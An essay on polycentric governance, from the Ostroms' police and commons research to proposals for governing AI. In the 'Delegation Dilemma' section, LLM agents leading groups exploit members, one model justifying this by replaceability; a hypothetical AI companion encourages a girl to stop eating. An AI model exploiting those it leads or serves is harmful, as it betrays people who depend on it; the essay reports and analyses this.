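The idea of polycentric governance comes from a dispute about American cities. A city and its suburbs might contain dozens of towns, school boards and water districts. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into one government, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) nicknamed "Gargantua". The three called a political system polycentric if it has many formally independent centres of decision-making. To work as a system, the centres also have to take account of each other by competing, making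 contracts or bringing their disputes to a central body.

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) restated three conditions for a polycentric system to be efficient. Each unit of government should match the scale of the problem it handles, units should cooperate where they all benefit, and they need some way to settle conflicts. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules that hold the units together.

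Polycentric governance also differs from decentralisation. In a decentralised system, as Allen (2013) explains, a centre has given out some authority and could presumably take it back, whereas a polycentric system has no such centre.

| | Archipelago | Polycentric order |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs a person | One community, on most matters | Several bodies, each on some matters |
| Membership | Usually one community at a time | Several at once |
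| What a dissatisfied member can do | Mainly leave | Leave one body, argue inside it, or appeal to another |
| Size of the deciding body | The community, whatever the question | Larger or smaller, depending on the question |
| At the top | One global layer | Nobody with the last word on everything |

Polycentric governance, in which jurisdictions overlap with no ruler above them, differs most from Alexander's UniGov. Kukathas described a similar arrangement, but he offered a mistreated member little beyond the hope of leaving. Dutch Catholics, who had their own schools and unions but obeyed the same criminal law as everyone else, came closer to living in a polycentric order.

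### Evidence from police and fisheries

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, tested the reformers' belief that bigger police departments work better. Her group compared similar neighbourhoods, some policed by a small local department and some by a large city force, by surveying residents about crime and the police. In the Chicago study, two poor, mostly Black suburbs spent far less on police than the city did in similar neighbourhoods, yet served their residents about as well or better. The group also studied Indianapolis and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across several measures, the researchers found no case where a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods.

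Another study, of 80 metropolitan areas, found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments got more done with the same resources in areas with many departments. But the best size depended on the task, since areas did better with only a few providers of radio communication and crime laboratories.

Elinor Ostrom then studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, which can run out and are hard to fence off. Many economists expected users to ruin them unless a government or a private owner took control. Her team screened more than 500 case studies to find comparable ones. Of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 72% performed well, compared with about 40% of the 12 run by government agencies. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where.

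Laboratory experiments supported the pessimists when people could not communicate. A group of eight would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into a shared resource, while the theory of selfish players predicted 64. Groups that could not communicate put in more than 64. Letting people talk reduced the overuse, although nothing enforced their promises.

Ostrom hoped to identify the specific rules behind success, but there were too many. The team found 27 kinds of rule just about who could use a resource. She turned instead to broader "design principles" that long-lasting arrangements had and failed ones lacked:

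1. People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. The government recognises users' right to make their own rules.
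8. Where a resource is part of a larger system, people organise its governance in nested levels.

The fifth principle casts doubt on an assumption in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model of federations, that states stop cooperating forever after a single violation. Ostrom's team found no group of resource users that punished people this way.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that tested the principles. About two-thirds supported them. Some critics read the principles very rigidly and argued that successful groups were more flexible. The reviewers also found three principles too general and split each into two, for example by separating the boundary of the user group from that of the resource.

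This is good evidence that people can govern themselves without a single authority, but weaker evidence that self-government caused the good results, because farmers may have kept control of the systems that were easiest to run. The users also agreed on what success meant, since everyone wanted water next year. The town and the online network have no such shared measure for deciding whether a companion is a moral patient. The seventh principle also assumes a government willing to recognise local rules.

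### A family with five authorities

Suppose a family in the town belongs to the congregation and wants an AI companion for their thirteen-year-old daughter. In a polycentric order, five bodies might each have a say.

| Body | What it decides | What the family can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Town | The minimum age, and use in local schools | Vote, campaign or move |
| Professional body for child psychologists | Standards for companions that offer counselling | Complain, or use a companion without counselling |
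| Congregation | What the companion teaches about the faith | Petition the elders, or resign |
| AI developer | Limits on what the model will do | Comment on the rules, or switch supplier |
| Treaty organisation | Dangerous abilities, and manipulation across borders | Little, except through a government |

Polycentric governance makes some of the archipelago's problems easier to solve. A father who wants his daughter to get straight answers can ask the professional body whether a companion that counsels a child may steer her away from doubt, so he need not choose between obeying the elders and leaving the faith. If the network's companions start approaching the town's children, the treaty organisation can deal with that without judging the network's beliefs about machine minds. An adult whose elders will not let her leave can turn to the town's court, and the developer can cut off the service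 that helps them hold her, so her freedom no longer depends on a single enforcer being both strong and honest.

But responsibility is harder to assign in a polycentric order than in an archipelago, which would have a community to hold responsible. Suppose the companion encourages the girl to stop eating. The developer blames the congregation's instructions, the elders blame the model, and the professional body says it approved an earlier version. A polycentric order could still make one party, perhaps the developer, compensate the family first and then recover money from the others.

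Overlapping authority also allows forum shopping, which means choosing the authority most likely to give the answer one wants. This can protect people, as when Christian women in the Ottoman Empire took inheritance disputes to an Islamic court for a larger share. But a developer could also take its AI companion to the most lenient professional body. *Global AI Governance* (2025) warns that incompatible national rules already allow forum shopping between countries, and calls for a unified framework. Large companies can usually afford to compare forums more easily than families can, so professional bodies, like competing enforcers of exit, would need a common minimum standard.

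### When leaders can replace those who leave

Having many centres does not guarantee that their leaders will treat people well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models groups whose members share a fixed cost of 1 a round. A leader can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from her each round. The exploited member is locked in for five rounds and then leaves. After every round, the game has a 99% chance of continuing.

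In a group of seven, her departure raises the leader's share of the cost from 1/7 to 1/6. The game should last about 95 rounds after the lock-in, so the leader would lose about 2.3 and gain only about 2.0 from exploiting her. In a group of eight, the leader would lose only about 1.7, so exploiting her would bring a net gain. A group of two fails because its members each lose 0.6 a round by giving up control of their own decisions and save only 0.5. Groups therefore need between three and seven members, and thirty people would need between five and ten leaders.

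Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 AI agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, play the game in ten simulations. In 117 of 200 periods there were at least two groups of a suitable size, but groups kept growing too large, exploiting members, breaking up and forming again. Leaders captured 92% of the gains from cooperation when everyone started out independent, and 104% when everyone started under one leader. In the second case, the other members were worse off than they would have been alone.

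The rules required exploited members to leave, but leaders could often replace them. In the same situations, a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, began new exploitation 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations emphasized replacements much more, while Luna's put more emphasis on the lasting disadvantage of losing members.

Ten simulations with one language model provide little evidence about people. The set-up is also closer to an archipelago than to the polycentric governance Vincent and Elinor Ostrom described, because each agent could belong to only one group and had no vote or court. The results suggest that many competing leaders offer poor protection if leaving is the only remedy. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed a single large group when monitoring was cheap but many small ones without monitoring.

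They also distinguish the number of centres from how differently those centres behave. If the family's five authorities all took advice from the same AI model, they might share its mistakes, and anyone who could influence that model would not have to capture each authority separately.

### Proposals for governing AI

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI rules, and that networks of governments, companies and civil society may suit the task better than a hierarchy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles to AI that groups hold in common. It also draws on the political scientist James Scott's point that central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge. Leibo and colleagues would focus less on removing every AI's desire for power and more on institutions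 that stop any person, company or AI from getting too much of it.

Overlapping bodies already deal with AI, but they hardly form a system in Vincent Ostrom's sense. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews a 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance and notes that the book never mentions an architect. It adds that powerful actors hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end.

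Audrey Tang's programme, Plurality, emphasises voice more. *Communal AI for a Plural World* (Tang, 2025) describes scam advertisements in Taiwan that used fabricated videos of celebrities such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A few private laboratories abroad decided which advertisements were acceptable. In March 2024 Taiwan brought together about 450 randomly chosen citizens to discuss the problem online in small groups. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements.

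In *Reframing Impact*, Tang (2026) argues that fraud would continue even if every country signed a treaty against it, so people also need better technology for defending themselves together. That is plausible, but the Taiwanese citizens' advice had force because a state could impose it on foreign companies.

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang warns against a future in which people become a garden and AI the gardener. Tang proposes instead that each community have a local AI steward, called a *kami* after the Japanese spirits of particular places. A river's steward would have no authority over the forest's. *civic ai*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes such stewards as putting a community's relationships ahead of their own survival. A small part of this already exists. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, classifies content under whatever written policy a community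 gives it, and communities can run it on their own computers.

When stewards or communities disagree, Tang would settle the matter one level up, "but never at the very top level". In conversation with Tang, Plex doubted this would be enough, because every local step may look good while the whole system moves towards something nobody wanted. For example, a hundred towns might each make their companions slightly more persuasive to keep up with the others.

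### Do catastrophic risks need one authority?

Plex wanted someone at the top who could punish rule-breakers, and Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions supports this too. Polycentric governance may also be too slow. If five bodies must all agree before anyone shuts down a dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing within a day, there is only a 59% chance that all five will agree by then.

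If any one of five bodies can order a pause, a needed pause is almost certain to happen, but so are some false alarms. If each body independently orders a needless pause in 2% of months, there will be at least one in about 10% of months. A polycentric system can therefore act quickly if it decides in advance which powers a single body may use alone. It still needs someone to enforce the pause in a community that refuses.

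Defenders can answer that polycentric governance is compatible with binding rules shared by all communities on a few matters. Vincent Ostrom accepted that a mostly polycentric system may contain elements with a single centre. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes international coordination on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and would let societies experiment with the rest.

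In rough outline, members of the Montreal Protocol, which Tang had offered Plex as a precedent, accepted binding deadlines but enforced them at home, and together they restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country sets its own climate target, and global emissions have risen since, though they might have risen more without it. Few companies made the ozone-damaging chemicals, and few can train the most capable AI models today, so a binding rule on training is at least conceivable.

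Someone also has to get such a rule started. Leibo and colleagues point out that even people who all want to prevent human extinction disagree about what sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, and that each may hold back for fear that the others will not join.

### Who decides last?

Thomas Hobbes argued that a commonwealth with one system of law needs an ultimate authority, which is itself above the law. Vincent Ostrom objected that if one body has final authority over everything, nobody can enforce a constitution against it. He thought nobody had yet worked out how a specialised enforcer could solve this problem. He proposed giving separate bodies the power to block one another and letting citizens take officials to court. Some citizens would also have to be prepared to disobey a law they considered unconstitutional, and to accept punishment if the courts disagreed.

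This is a serious reply to the paradox of enforcing exit, because it checks the enforcer without placing another enforcer above it. But someone still has the final say on each matter, and someone must decide which matter a dispute is about. When a family leaves the online network and wants to delete its AI companion, the town sees a dispute about property, the network sees one about a member's life, and a treaty organisation might see one about the minimum treatment of digital minds. Each would have the final say if its description were accepted. The 1961 definition allowed for central bodies that resolve conflicts, and whoever runs them would choose between these descriptions.

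Polycentric governance therefore spreads final authority without removing the need for it. This still helps, because a family that loses before one body can often turn to another, which it could not do under UniGov. It helps least when two bodies both consider a question too important to concede. The United States, Vincent Ostrom's main example of a polycentric constitution, fought a civil war over slavery. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, despite a federal court's order to admit them. The students could attend regularly only after President Eisenhower sent in the army.
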